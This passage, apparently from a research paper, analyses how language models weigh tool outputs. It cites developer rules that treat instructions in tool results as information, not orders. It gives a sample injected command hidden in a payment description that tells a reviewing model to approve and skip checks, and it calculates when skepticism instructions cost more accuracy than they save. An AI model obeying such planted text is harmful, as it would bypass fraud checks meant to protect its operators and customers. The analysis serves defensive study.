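Some of the general rules that developers publish for their models cover tool outputs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior", also gives instructions inside a tool output no authority by default.

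These rules are mainly a defence against people who hide commands in web pages or files. If a model reviewing a payment finds "approve this and skip the remaining checks" in the description, it should not obey, and it should probably treat the words as suspicious. A fraud score of 0.9 contains no command, so the rules don't determine how much weight the model should give it. A model could follow them perfectly and still repeat every wrong score, date or name that a tool returned.

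Anthropic also asks Claude to match its trust in a channel of information to how secure the channel is. This addresses over-reliance more directly, but a secure channel can still carry errors, such as the mistakes of a classifier that nobody has tampered with.

Some tool outputs mix facts with instructions, such as the policy notes that recommended the wrong function in the study by Waqas and colleagues. If the company really had such a policy, ignoring the note would have been a mistake. The model has to make a factual judgment about whether the note accurately reports what the company wants.

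### What does distrust cost?

A model that doubts every tool would adopt few errors, but it would also lose much of the benefit of using tools. For example, access to the tool, which was working correctly, raised GPT-4.1's score by 24 problems in 1,000, but the instruction to treat code as a hint reduced that gain by 19.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool fails. Suppose a remedy lowers adoption by *a* percentage points when the tool is wrong, and lowers accuracy by *c* points when it is right. Even if every error the model avoids becomes a right answer, the remedy improves overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong more often than

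*c* / (*a* + *c*)

With search, the "compare" instruction lowered adoption by 7.8 points and accuracy by 3.3, so it would help overall only if the search engine were wrong more than about 30% of the time. With summaries, the threshold is 31%. Preference training of Qwen3 30B lowered adoption by 4.7 points and accuracy by 1.7, so its threshold is 27%. In practice the thresholds are higher, because a model that rejects a wrong output doesn't always find the right answer.

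If only 1% of searches were misleading, the "compare" instruction would prevent at most eight errors per 10,000 searches and cause about 327. It could still make sense where repeating a false claim does at least forty times as much harm as failing to give a true one. The "verify" instruction did not lower average accuracy, so it is the safer choice, although it requires extra tool calls.

More specific warnings might cause less unnecessary doubt. If a company tells its reviewing model only that the fraud classifier is sometimes wrong, the model has a reason to doubt every score. The company could instead explain that the classifier has no information about links between accounts and often misses money moving around a ring of them. The model could then look further when a case might involve linked accounts, and would have no new reason to doubt the classifier's score for an ordinary stolen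 card.
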